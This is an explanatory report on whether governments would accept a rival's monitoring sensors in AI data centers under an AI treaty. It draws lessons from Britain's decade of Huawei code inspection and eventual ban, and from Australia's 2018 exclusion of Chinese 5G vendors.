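# What national bans on foreign telecom and security equipment show about whether states would accept foreign sensors in AI data centers

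## What treaty sensors would do and why a host might refuse them

A treaty sensor is a monitoring device that would sit inside a data center under an international agreement and help to show what the AI chips there are doing. No such agreement exists yet, and much of the hardware has not been built, though researchers have been working on designs for several years. The host, which technical papers call the Prover, is the state where the sensors would be installed, together with the companies that run its data centers. The inspecting side, or Verifier, is the state or international body that relies on the readings. In an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, each would both host sensors and inspect the other.

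Many of the governments whose consent would matter most have spent years keeping each other's equipment out of places far less sensitive than AI data centers. The United States, Britain and Australia restrict products from the Chinese network makers Huawei and ZTE or the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, and China is replacing foreign hardware with its own. It is still unclear whether these governments would let a rival's device into the rooms where their companies train AI, but these restrictions are some of the best evidence available.

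### Why an agreement would need devices in the building

If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing used to train any AI model, a state that kept the agreement while the other cheated would put itself at a disadvantage and get nothing in return. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may therefore refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can check on one another. It also identifies a commercial motive for verification. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips partly because it cannot tell a buyer's civilian uses from military ones, and if buyers could prove what their chips were doing, it might lift some sweeping bans and allow sales. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western authors, argues more broadly that verification could allow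 the two countries to cooperate more on risks that cross borders.

Satellites and spies can roughly show how many data centers a rival is building and how much power it is bringing to them, but they do not reliably reveal what the chips compute, which is what the agreement would regulate. Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the monitored state would have to cooperate. One of their schemes combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers with a separate facility that both sides have vetted. They think a few years of serious effort could make it work.

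Counting chips on a visit would not show whether a host is training AI models either. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language digest from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, notes that most chips that run finished models can also train new ones. A host that says it only runs models would still need to prove it some other way.

Baker and colleagues take seriously the option of having chips report on their own work, because it would give the fullest view of that work, but they worry about security. Chip companies compete on speed, individual researchers with small budgets have broken the protections of leading firms, and a hardware flaw usually can't be fixed after manufacture. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate device can be added to chips already in place, and its designers can put security ahead of speed.

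The other alternative is to rely on people, through whistleblower programs and staff interviews. These need little new technology, but they work only if enough employees know about a violation and one of them talks, and automation could shrink the number who know. Baker and colleagues want several independent checks for this reason. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) stresses that physical inspections can often replace missing technology, so a host could refuse sensors without making an agreement uncheckable. It would have to accept more human access in exchange, however, and a government that objects to foreign sensors in its data centers may also object to foreign inspectors.

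### The main kinds of device

A network tap copies or logs data passing between chips, servers or racks (the cabinets that hold servers). Chips training a large model together exchange a great deal of data, so an analyst can check a random sample of the traffic against the job the host declared. If the host declared that a cluster was answering chatbot queries but the sample contains traffic from a training run, the declaration is false.

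How much a tap picks up depends on how close it sits to the chip. To capture everything that passes between chips, engineers would have to redesign cutting-edge equipment that is proprietary or shares a package with the chip. A tap between racks avoids much of that work but misses whatever stays inside a rack. A tap is also useless unless the host leaves the traffic unencrypted or shares the key, and either would make a host uncomfortable because those links may carry its most valuable data.

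An analog sensor records a physical quantity such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, without reading the data being processed. It could sit on a single chip or serve a whole rack. Inspectors would use its readings for what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. They would estimate the total work a cluster did in a month, in chip-hours, and subtract the work in the jobs the host declared. The host would pass if the unexplained remainder was too small for a forbidden training run. Warning signs would be declared jobs that seem oddly slow, chips that draw more power than those jobs need, or readings whose detailed pattern does not match the declared jobs.

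But the bookkeeping is only as accurate as *D*, and a host could declare a harmless job and run another. The inspecting side would therefore also re-run randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on chips it trusts and compare the results. Even a regime built on power meters thus needs some of the host's code and data to go to a computer that the host does not solely control, although the host could supervise that computer and limit what leaves it.

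Cameras would watch the room to confirm that nobody removes chips or interferes with the other equipment. Data centers already have security cameras, and international inspectors have long used them at nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues class cameras as a supplement because they cannot show what a chip is computing.

A tamper-evident enclosure is a casing that shows whether someone has opened it. It could surround a sensor or computing equipment, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the enclosures. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it may connect to. The processor would sit inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A host would have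 reason to treat such a device differently from one that only takes measurements, because it could also restrict or destroy the host's chips.

### How many devices

Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping margins of error small may require a sensor or tap for every AI chip in a data center, which would mean making and installing millions of them. For comparison, they cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, up from half a million the year before, and the H100 was only one model from one company. Using one device per rack would cut the number sharply, if the inspecting side could accept larger errors.

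Those errors could hide a large amount of AI work. If the estimate of total work at a data center with 100,000 chips were off by 5 percent, a figure used here only for illustration, the output of 5,000 chips could go unnoticed. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale AI work. The cheaper arrangement therefore suits an early agreement with generous limits but would work poorly for a strict one.

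The number of sites could grow too. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, in which case an agreement would have to cover small facilities as well as giant ones. A host that accepted the per-chip version would be doing something closer to equipping a national phone network than to admitting a few instruments at a few gates.

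### Espionage and sabotage

Baker and colleagues, who propose these devices, concede the main objection to them, which is that without strong precautions, taps and analog sensors "could be designed with hidden functionalities for espionage or sabotage". A hidden function that gives an outsider access to a device, or control over it, is usually called a backdoor.

AI data centers hold material that spies would want. A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Data centers also hold the algorithms behind the model, its training data and whatever users have typed in. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will also use AI for secret work, and that an agreement might have to cover that work too. A tap sits directly on the lines that carry such material. An analog sensor has a much narrower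 legitimate function, but a device labeled "power meter" could contain a radio, so the host has to judge the device that is delivered rather than its specification.

A sensor that reports only the agreed readings raises a milder form of the same problem, since its purpose is to give a rival information about the host. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that demonstrates compliance may itself make a state less secure. Even if every backdoor were removed, the host would still care how much the agreed readings revealed.

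A host might also fear sabotage, and the number of devices adds to the risk. If millions of identical units sat beside a country's AI chips, a single hostile command might reach all of them. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping the devices off the internet, partly so that the inspecting side could not easily send a message to many at once. The update channel, through which a maker can change a device's software after installation, raises the same concern, because an update could make a sensor harmful even if it was harmless when the host's engineers took it apart.

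The damage a device could do also depends on what the agreement allows it to do. A meter with no connection to the controls has few ways to cause damage, but a processor with the authority to cut a chip off from its neighbors could cause it without a backdoor, since a false alarm or a malicious order sent through the proper route would be enough to disconnect the chip.

The inspecting side has the reverse worry, that the host will tamper with a device so that it reports innocent readings. Any treaty sensor would therefore have to pass two checks. In certification, the host confirms that the device cannot spy on or harm the facility. In authentication, the inspecting side confirms that the device reports accurately and that nobody has altered it. These checks conflict because a host would feel safest with a device it had built and could open at any time, which is the device the inspecting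 side would trust least. Proposed safeguards, such as simple open designs that both sides vet, aim to let one device pass both checks.

### What vendor exclusions can show

No government has yet had to decide whether to accept such sensors. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but the reported terms include no monitoring equipment.

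That leaves indirect evidence. The closest comes from exclusions, which are laws, orders or procurement rules that keep a foreign vendor's or country's products out of particular networks or sites. Governments usually aim them at a high-risk vendor, meaning a supplier they believe a hostile state could direct, whether or not anyone has shown wrongdoing. Officials who impose an exclusion have had to decide how far to trust equipment they do not fully control, and a host would face the same decision about a treaty sensor.

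The comparison is imperfect, and some of the differences make a host more likely to accept sensors while others make it less likely. A phone company that cannot buy from Huawei can buy from someone else, but a host that rejects the other side's sensors may lose the agreement, and with it the right to put its own sensors in the rival's data centers. Treaty devices could also be far simpler than a phone network, and the host could have a say in their design. But an AI data center is more sensitive than most of the places the bans cover, and a treaty sensor openly collects information for a rival, whereas Huawei's critics had to argue that its equipment might do so.

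A bare count of bans would therefore prove little. The details are more useful, and four questions bring them out in each case.

1. What did the government fear? If officials had found a flaw, repair might satisfy them. If they feared that a foreign state could order the vendor to plant a backdoor later, a clean inspection today would settle little, and a treaty sensor with an open update channel would meet the same objection.
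2. Which mitigations did it try or refuse? A mitigation is a safeguard meant to make distrusted equipment acceptable, such as code inspection or limits on where operators may install it. Where inspection failed because the product was vast and kept changing, a small fixed device might still pass. Where a government refused inspection on principle, better engineering would not help.
3. How far did the exclusion reach? A rule on new purchases for government offices reflects less alarm than an order to rip out working equipment nationwide. A rule that extends to individual components could also catch the parts inside a sensor.
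4. What did it exempt? Exemptions reveal which risks a government will live with, and at what price. Equipment that stays because it is cheap, simple or far from anything secret may resemble some treaty sensors more closely than the equipment that goes.

The answers need some suspicion, because a government's stated reasons may mix security with trade policy. The United States and China discuss both in the same talks. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent described the understanding on military AI, said the two leaders had also had a "robust discussion" on trade policy, and defended limits on chip sales. That week, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Bessent attributed China's few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it can buy under license, to its effort to build its own. That is one side's view, and the few orders alone don't show whether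 China distrusts an American chip or plans to favor Chinese ones.

A ban that mainly protects domestic manufacturers is weak evidence that a government would refuse treaty sensors, since the sensors would take few sales from anyone. If a government keeps a ban that costs its own companies heavily and benefits no local supplier, that is much better evidence that it really fears foreign equipment.

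## Britain and Huawei: a decade of inspection, then a ban

Britain is a useful first case because trade protection explains little of what it did. Its mobile operators bought most of their radio equipment from Huawei, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, so a ban on Huawei would mainly send orders to other foreign companies. British officials had also spent years looking for a way to keep Huawei. They began managing its presence in the country's networks in about 2004, and from 2010 a team of vetted engineers read the company's code. As late as January 2020 the government decided that Huawei could supply part of the new 5G phone networks, but it reversed that decision in July.

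### The Evaluation Centre

The engineers worked at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in November 2010 in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei's British subsidiary owned it and Huawei agreed its budget, but the government made most of the important decisions. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a branch of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, led the hiring of senior staff, approved the yearly program of work and decided which products were relevant to national security. Staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until their clearance came through, which typically took six months. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

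The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes how the Board had supervised the Centre since 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired the Board, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the phone companies. It worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. Each year, security-cleared Ernst & Young auditors paid by the government checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the Centre. They found patchy record-keeping and late deliveries of hardware, but no major concerns.

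The engineers had Huawei's source code and could ask for its hardware, and a new building let them run copies of several operators' networks side by side. According to the Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), HCSEC had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and had completed 39 evaluations of individual products that year, up from 27 the year before. The NCSC wanted it to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. HCSEC normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, but if a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, Huawei might have to wait for the details while British networks protected themselves. The Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) disclosed that this happened in 2019.

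This arrangement was close to the certification a host would carry out on a treaty sensor, with the maker handing over its designs and the host's own vetted engineers checking them. In its *1st Annual Report*, covering 2014–15, the HCSEC Oversight Board told the National Security Adviser that the risks from Huawei's involvement in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated", and it gave the same advice in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016). In July 2018 it offered only "limited assurance", and it gave no stronger assurance in 2019 or 2020. One of the main reasons was that nobody could show that British networks ran the same code HCSEC had inspected.

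### Matching the code to the running software

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that equipment runs. HCSEC studied source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. HCSEC's findings applied to those networks only if the binaries were built from the code it had studied. A company could supply clean source code and ship a binary built from something else, either to deceive inspectors or by accident because it was disorganized.

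Inspectors can check whether the binary in the network matches the source code by building the code themselves, with the maker's tools and settings, and comparing the two binaries. The Board called a match "binary equivalence." They need not be identical, but the inspectors should be able to explain any difference.

HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed, because the Huawei team that prepared the code had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei committed to providing all of it, and by the end of 2017 it had sent replacement packages for all the earlier products. The engineers noticed that every new package contained more code than the old one. So HCSEC had spent most of its first seven years reviewing incomplete code, including the years when the Board declared the risks sufficiently mitigated.

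Huawei could not reliably build the same binary twice from the same source, so having the complete code did not solve the problem. The NCSC and HCSEC asked it to work on this for four products from different parts of its range. By the 2018 report, much effort on all sides had produced one repeatable build, for a piece of broadband equipment. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

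HCSEC looked into the causes and found that the virtual machines (simulated computers) on which Huawei built its software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some of the compilers could give different output from the same input. Components with the same version number differed significantly, and some components went back a version when the overall product moved forward. The test cannot work if honest builds vary at random, because an inspector who finds a mismatch has no practical way to tell whether it comes from a hidden function or from a disorderly build process.

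Huawei did improve, and by the end of 2019 HCSEC had matched eight product builds. Huawei had also promised to make this possible, from December 2020, for every official release of its carrier products sold in Britain. But the NCSC doubted that the matches would last, because they came from a special project for one country and Huawei's ordinary way of building software still did not produce them.

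Updates added to the inspectors' work, since they have to match and read each new version. Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station in 2019, and Huawei's patches changed large parts of the product. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the Centre had to analyze different code for each operator even when they had all bought the same product. Huawei said the versions belonged to one global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this, so it could not rely on anyone else's analysis.

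Even a perfect match shows only that the inspectors are reading the right code. They still have to find any flaws in it.

### What the engineers found

HCSEC found many flaws. For the 2019 report, it compared two versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base station, the later of which was supposed to include all the company's improvements. The earlier version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a free and widely used library for encrypting network traffic, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies from 14 releases. The later version had improved, with only 6 full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still seemed to contain code with 10 publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

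HCSEC also checked the functions that Huawei's code used to copy data in memory. Unsafe versions of these functions do not check that the data will fit, which attackers have long exploited to take over machines, and Huawei's own rules forbade them. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, HCSEC counted more than 600 direct uses of unsafe functions for copying blocks of memory, about 11 percent of the total. For functions that copy text, the share was 22 percent. In some places, programmers had defined a function with "safe" in its name that only called the unsafe one. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

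HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to HCSEC's growing skill and to a few especially badly written components, so the increase does not show that the products were getting worse.

The Board had less success getting Huawei to change. In the fall of 2018 it asked for a plan to repair only the 4G base station. Huawei sent a document that mostly described its existing processes, and the NCSC and the operators rejected it. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering, which the Board called "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". A year later the NCSC had still seen no credible plan. When Huawei repaired critical flaws in its broadband equipment in 2019, it added a command that could switch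 off some of the product's protective checks.

Another problem was that many of Huawei's circuit boards ran an old operating system whose maker would end normal support in 2020, years before the boards were due to retire. A flaw in any program on that system could expose everything else on the board. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected boards by December 2019. According to the Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), they dealt with another 35 percent during 2020, while 23 percent reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter still to fix. A host that discovered a flaw in treaty sensors attached to millions of chips would face a similar repair job, although data centers are easier to reach than equipment scattered across a country.

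In both 2019 and 2020, the NCSC told the Board that it did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference", and it attributed them to poor engineering. It also did not know of anyone exploiting the vulnerabilities found in 2019 against British networks. In a statement about the 2019 findings, Huawei (2019) announced that the Board had confirmed there were no backdoors in Huawei's equipment, but the Board had not confirmed this. It had the NCSC's judgment about where the known flaws came from, and it had warned that it could not be confident HCSEC was reading the code that British networks ran.

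Whether a flaw is a deliberate backdoor or a careless mistake matters less to a defender than it might seem. Any attacker who finds a careless flaw can use it, and Chinese intelligence could do so without Huawei's help.

### The compromise of January 2020

Officials also distrusted Huawei for reasons other than poor engineering. The NCSC (2020) cited the company's large share of the British market, China's record of state cyberattacks on Britain, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, under which Beijing could order Huawei to act against British interests. Inspecting Huawei's code could do little to guard against such an order.

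The government's answer, announced on January 28, 2020, was to keep inspecting Huawei's equipment and also to restrict where operators could put it. The policy relied on a distinction between the core of a network, where central systems identify customers, direct traffic and control everything else, and the access network of masts and local lines that connects people to it. Australia had already rejected that distinction for 5G in 2018. Britain accepted it, and the NCSC advised operators to follow these rules for any high-risk vendor:

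- Its equipment should have no role in the core, in networks directly involved in running the government, in safety-related systems for critical infrastructure, or near certain sites important to national security.
- Elsewhere in 5G and full-fiber broadband networks, its share should not exceed 35 percent. For 5G access this meant at most 35 percent of an operator's traffic and also at most 35 percent of its base station sites. For fiber it meant 35 percent of the premises a network could serve.
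- No network should contain equipment from two high-risk vendors.
- Operators should use a high-risk vendor only if the NCSC had designed a mitigation plan for it. Huawei was the only one with such a plan.

The cap balanced the risk of exposure to China through Huawei equipment against the risk of depending on one or two other suppliers, whose failure or compromise could then affect the whole country. Operators above the limit had three years to comply. The advice was not yet legally binding, but it clearly rejected the position of the United States, which had pressed Britain to cut all ties with the company, according to *The U.K. may soon change its mind about Huawei* (Meyer, May 2020).

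The NCSC considered some functions too risky for a high-risk vendor, including network monitoring and anything related to lawful interception, the tapping of communications under legal authority. A treaty sensor that tapped the network in an AI data center would do similar work. The NCSC did let government departments keep sending their own traffic over public networks that contained Huawei equipment, because the departments secured that traffic independently and did not need to trust the network. This is a useful safeguard against suspect hardware, but it would not work with a tap, which has to read the traffic.

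### The American chip rule and the reversal

The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in May 2019. This hurt Huawei less than it might have, because in most cases the restrictions covered a foreign-made product only if more than 25 percent of it consisted of controlled American goods or technology. Huawei had also stockpiled parts, and it could design its own chips to replace many American ones. The NCSC took the listing into account in January 2020 and still thought it could manage the risk.

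On May 15, 2020, the US government restricted the supply of chips that Huawei designed for itself. A factory anywhere in the world now needed an American license to supply Huawei with a chip that Huawei had helped design, if the factory's equipment was a direct product of controlled US technology. A second provision appeared to restrict transfers within Huawei of items it had made using American technology or software. The 25 percent threshold gave no protection from these restrictions. Because chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, the NCSC saw no way for a supplier to make Huawei's own chips legally without a license, and it did not expect the US government to grant many licenses.

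The rule immediately threatened HCSEC's work. The Centre was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List, so Huawei might no longer be able to send it equipment or designs to examine. To avoid this, Huawei and the NCSC moved the Centre into a new company that was not on the list in November 2020, and its work continued.

The bigger problem was Huawei's future products. Huawei could rebuild them around general-purpose chips from other companies, but the NCSC did not trust it to do that safely, given its record in software. Or it could try to make chips with tools that contained no American technology, which the NCSC would normally expect to take decades. Either way, British networks would receive hurriedly redesigned equipment. If Huawei took the second route, HCSEC, which had a staff of about 40 and little prospect of hiring many more, would have to assess unfamiliar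 design tools as well as the products made with them. The NCSC thought this might be impossible.

On July 14 the National Security Council, chaired by Prime Minister Boris Johnson, acted on that advice. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, Huawei could not supply new equipment for British 5G networks after December 31, 2020, and operators would have to remove their existing Huawei equipment from those networks by the end of 2027.

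In its recommendations, the NCSC said it would still support the use of Huawei equipment that predated the sanctions, including 5G equipment, because it understood that equipment's defects fairly well. It also wanted to let Huawei keep supplying fiber broadband equipment for a short time, since only one other large supplier was available and depending on that supplier seemed more dangerous than using Huawei. It opposed removing all Huawei equipment quickly because it thought this would harm the networks' security and reliability more than leaving the equipment in place.

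### From advice to legal orders

Until then the government had relied on operators to follow advice. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which came into force that November, let ministers issue orders. The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* gives the legal test, which is that the minister must consider an order necessary in the interests of national security. On October 13, 2022, the government formally designated Huawei and sent directions to 35 operators. The main deadlines, as the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) lists them, were:

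| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Install no new Huawei equipment in 5G networks |
| January 28, 2023 | Remove Huawei equipment from sites significant to national security |
| October 31, 2023 | Reduce Huawei to 35 percent of the full-fiber access network |
| December 31, 2023 | Remove Huawei equipment from the network core |
| End of 2027 | Remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks |

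Operators also had to stop installing sanctions-affected Huawei equipment in full-fiber networks, which ended the exception the NCSC had wanted in 2020. But the fiber rules capped Huawei's share and did not require operators to remove all of its equipment. A vendor the government had formally labeled a national security risk could therefore still serve up to about a third of the homes on a broadband network.

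The government had originally proposed earlier deadlines, January 2023 for the core and July 2023 for the fiber cap. It postponed both because the pandemic and supply shortages had delayed a few operators, and rushing could have caused outages, but it kept the 2027 deadline. Ofcom's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003* provides for collecting information on whether operators comply. A company that fails in its duties can be fined up to 10 percent of turnover, or £100,000 a day if the failure continues. The interim deadlines have all passed, and operators have about a year left before the final one. The deadlines do not show how much Huawei equipment remains, but the extensions show that some companies struggled to remove even part of it on time.

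### Did inspection fail, or did Washington decide?

One explanation for the ban is that inspection had failed. HCSEC first tried to match source code to binaries in 2011, and nine years later it could do so only through a special project. The NCSC had no confidence that Huawei would fix its engineering. The trade-press commentary *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* found the official reasons for the reversal plausible, but suggested that the earlier policy must have had "flimsy foundations".

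The dates do not fit this explanation very well. The Board published its most damaging report in March 2019, but ten months later the government still approved a limited role for Huawei. The NCSC also still considered the Evaluation Centre the best way to manage the risk, and saw the many faults it found as a sign that it was working. That view has some merit, because British engineers learned enough from inspection to keep using the equipment they had. But inspection did not lead Huawei to write good code, or the NCSC to accept Huawei in the core.

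The other explanation is that American pressure settled the matter. 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report* was subtitled "how the US forced the UK into a critical 5G decision", and the official record gives this explanation a good deal of support. The NCSC wrote that the May 2020 rule had caused it to change its advice, and the government repeated this reason in 2022. But persuasion by American officials had not been enough in January, and the May rule changed what equipment Huawei would be able to sell. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the London defense research institute RUSI, likewise argued that managing the risk was still the right approach in general but that Huawei's circumstances had changed.

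Huawei asked for more time. Jeremy Thompson, a vice president of Huawei UK, told a committee that the company had coped with the 2019 listing without interrupting supply and expected to have at least some answers to the new rule later in 2020, according to the business news site Verdict. The government did not wait for those answers. Waiting might not have helped. The NCSC expected Washington to keep tightening the sanctions until they worked, so a workaround would probably have lasted only until the next rule.

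The second explanation is stronger, although the two are connected. Without the chip rule, Britain would probably have kept the 35 percent cap, at least for a while. But HCSEC's findings help explain why the rule was so decisive. The NCSC might have given a redesign the benefit of the doubt if it had respected Huawei's software engineering. The order to remove 5G equipment already installed is harder to explain on technical grounds, since the NCSC was willing to go on covering it. Ministers may have worried about repairs and spare parts, or wanted to end the argument with Washington.

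This history is more encouraging for treaty sensors than the ban alone would suggest. For about 15 years, Britain accepted equipment from a company it believed a hostile state could command, as long as British engineers could examine the equipment and it was kept out of the most sensitive places. However, an AI data center may well count as one of those places. A government outside the arrangement could also disrupt it. If a treaty sensor used chips from a third country, new export controls could force a redesign and make the host restart its checks, so the parties would need to secure an exemption for the chips or stockpile them.

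A small, simple device that never changes would avoid many of the difficulties that HCSEC faced. HCSEC's engineers had to deal with huge products, several versions of each, constant patches, aging third-party components and a build process that Huawei itself did not fully control. The program inside a power meter could be short enough for a few people to read in full. If the maker designed the build to be repeatable from the start, the host could match the binary to the source code once and then check that each delivered unit held the same binary. With no update channel, there would be no new versions to check. Hardware would still be a problem, because matching the binary does not verify the chip that runs it. When Huawei began replacing American components in 2019, HCSEC found that it would need more effort and skill to analyze hardware and offer the same confidence as before. Designers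 of treaty sensors will have to give hosts a way to check the chips as well as the code.

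## Australia's 2018 decision on 5G suppliers

Australia shut Huawei out of 5G almost two years before Britain did, and it never set up a center to inspect the company's code. On August 23, 2018, the ministers Scott Morrison and Mitch Fifield issued a four-page statement on which suppliers could put a carrier in breach of its security duties. The statement, *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers* (Australian Government, 2018), does not mention Huawei, ZTE or China. Huawei's Australian branch said on Twitter that the government had told it Huawei and ZTE were banned (Engadget, 2018).

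### The foreign-direction test

The statement's legal force came from the Telecommunications Sector Security Reforms, which took effect on September 18, 2018. The reforms required phone companies to protect their networks against unauthorized access and interference, and to notify the government of planned changes that could make this harder. The government could also demand information from the companies, and it could issue binding directions if nothing else would deal with a serious risk.

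The guidance explained how ministers would interpret a carrier's duty to protect its 5G network. A carrier might fail to meet it by using vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", if those directions conflicted with Australian law. An extrajudicial direction is an order given outside the courts, for example by an intelligence agency.

Australia issued guidance to carriers rather than a formal ban. *5G and National Security*, a paper by Botton and Lee-Makiyama for the trade policy think tank ECIPE, describes the guidance as soft law that worked as a ban, because a carrier that ignored it would have to report its plans to a government with the power to stop them. The test formally applied to every country, but few companies could supply a 5G network. In *Preserving the Freedom of the Asia Pacific*, a speech he gave in London after losing office as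 prime minister, Turnbull (2019) counted four leading vendors: Ericsson, Nokia and two Chinese companies.

Australia had already tried something like Britain's compromise. It barred Huawei from its National Broadband Network in 2012 and kept Chinese vendors out of the core of 4G networks, but let them supply masts and base stations. Huawei became the country's largest 4G vendor. According to Mitchell, Huawei's director of public affairs in Australia, more than half of Australians used some Huawei equipment for mobile broadband.

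Trade protection is an unlikely motive, since Australia had no 5G manufacturer to protect. Mitchell, an interested party, predicted that the decision would make operators pay about 30 percent more for equipment, and said it had led one of them, TPG, to cancel its planned network. Turnbull himself expected Beijing to retaliate.

The Tribune's *Hobbling Huawei*, a Reuters investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former Western officials, found that the Australians had led the effort against Huawei, though Mitchell suspected that the idea came from Washington. Two Australian officials recalled that when Turnbull raised the danger in Washington in February 2018, the Americans listened but did not treat it as urgent. Australia's decision is therefore better evidence of real fear than Britain's, which followed an American rule that changed what Huawei could sell.

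### What the Signals Directorate's hackers concluded

The technical advice came from the Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic spy agency that breaks into foreign networks and helps defend Australian ones. Its head at the time explained the advice two months after the decision. Burgess (2018), in *Director-General ASD speech to ASPI National Security Dinner*, said the agency's intelligence and offensive experts had led the work.

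Simeon Gilding, who was on the team, described its method in a January 2020 essay that was among The Strategist's *Editors’ picks for 2020* (2020). The analysts imagined having the powers of China's 2017 intelligence law and control over a company that supplied 5G equipment abroad, then asked what they could do and whether anyone could stop them. They concluded that "we could be awesome, no one would know". If someone did find out, they could deny it, and the target would have spent too many billions on the equipment to remove it.

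They then looked for ways to stop such an attack. The journalist Peter Hartcher, who interviewed Turnbull and a senior intelligence official for his book *Red Zone*, reports that this took eight or nine months and that Turnbull wanted the agency to convince him the risk was unmanageable. The analysts filled a spreadsheet with more than 300 entries, which Burgess brought to the prime minister. The proposed measures included giving Australia full and sole access to the source code, having engineers carry out updates only in Australia, and requiring Huawei to hand over complete hardware schematics. On paper, these measures went further than Britain's arrangement, under which Huawei still built the software in China.

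The agency still judged the measures insufficient, largely because a supplier's help makes it much easier for an attacker to get in. A hacker normally has to find a flaw in the target's software, often one specific to that network, and may need to combine several. Defenders try to make this so difficult that the attacker gives up. A vendor's staff already have access because they maintain the equipment, and Gilding thought this reduced the effort of getting in to roughly zero. In a statement that Turnbull quoted, the directorate similarly said that a hostile state with lasting access to a network's staff, software or hardware would "only require the intent to act".

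Code review did not reassure Gilding either. He argued that an operator "one update away from being owned" cannot be confident that the code in its network is the code that reviewers checked. Even cleared staff checking each update might miss malware written by a first-rate intelligence agency, especially during an outage, when customers are demanding service. He also thought Britain would have had no need to cap Huawei's share at 35 percent if safeguards could contain the risk.

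The official in *Red Zone* thought that who designed the equipment mattered most. An intelligence agency that can talk to the designers can ask them to add a hidden function, such as a command that looks ordinary but shuts the equipment down on a secret signal. An outsider looking for that function has to work backward from the finished product. By this reasoning, equipment that Nokia or Ericsson designed and a Chinese factory assembled was less dangerous than Chinese-assembled equipment that was also designed by a Chinese company.

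Outsiders cannot check how well the 300 measures would have worked, because the agency has not published its analysis. Accounts also differ on how thoroughly it investigated. Burgess said his staff had consulted operators and vendors, but Mitchell complained that Australia, unlike Britain, Canada and New Zealand, had made no attempt to learn about Huawei at first hand and had never told the company what requirements it had to meet. More visits to Huawei might not have changed the result, however. Gilding wrote that his concerns were not about the company or the quality of its products, and the exercise assumed that the vendor would cooperate with Beijing. It could show how much damage a compelled vendor could do, but not how likely China was to give the order.

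### Why the edge no longer seemed safe

The fallback was to restrict Huawei to the edge of the network, in the masts and other radio equipment, as Australia had done with 4G. Operators keep the edge of a 4G network physically and logically separate from the core, so an attacker who compromises a mast has limited access to the rest of the network.

The directorate expected 5G to remove this separation or, as Turnbull put it in cabinet debates, "the core is no more". Functions that once needed dedicated machines in the core would become software that operators could run on ordinary computers wherever was most efficient. Some would have to run near the customer, because services such as remote surgery need very quick responses and distance adds delay. Sensitive functions would therefore end up beside or inside equipment from the edge supplier. Burgess warned that a threat in any part of a 5G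 network would then endanger all of it.

British experts disagreed. In a blog post that Mitchell quoted, Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, argued that operators could move protective systems outward along with the core functions. He wrote that pushing those functions all the way to each base station would be "utterly crazy" and that nobody yet had a use for it. He expected British operators to go no further than large metropolitan areas. RUSI's *5G Cyber Security* also found that core and edge remain technically distinct in 5G. In 2019, a committee of British MPs saw no technical grounds for a total ban, according to Computer Weekly's *No technical grounds to ban Huawei, DCMS told*.

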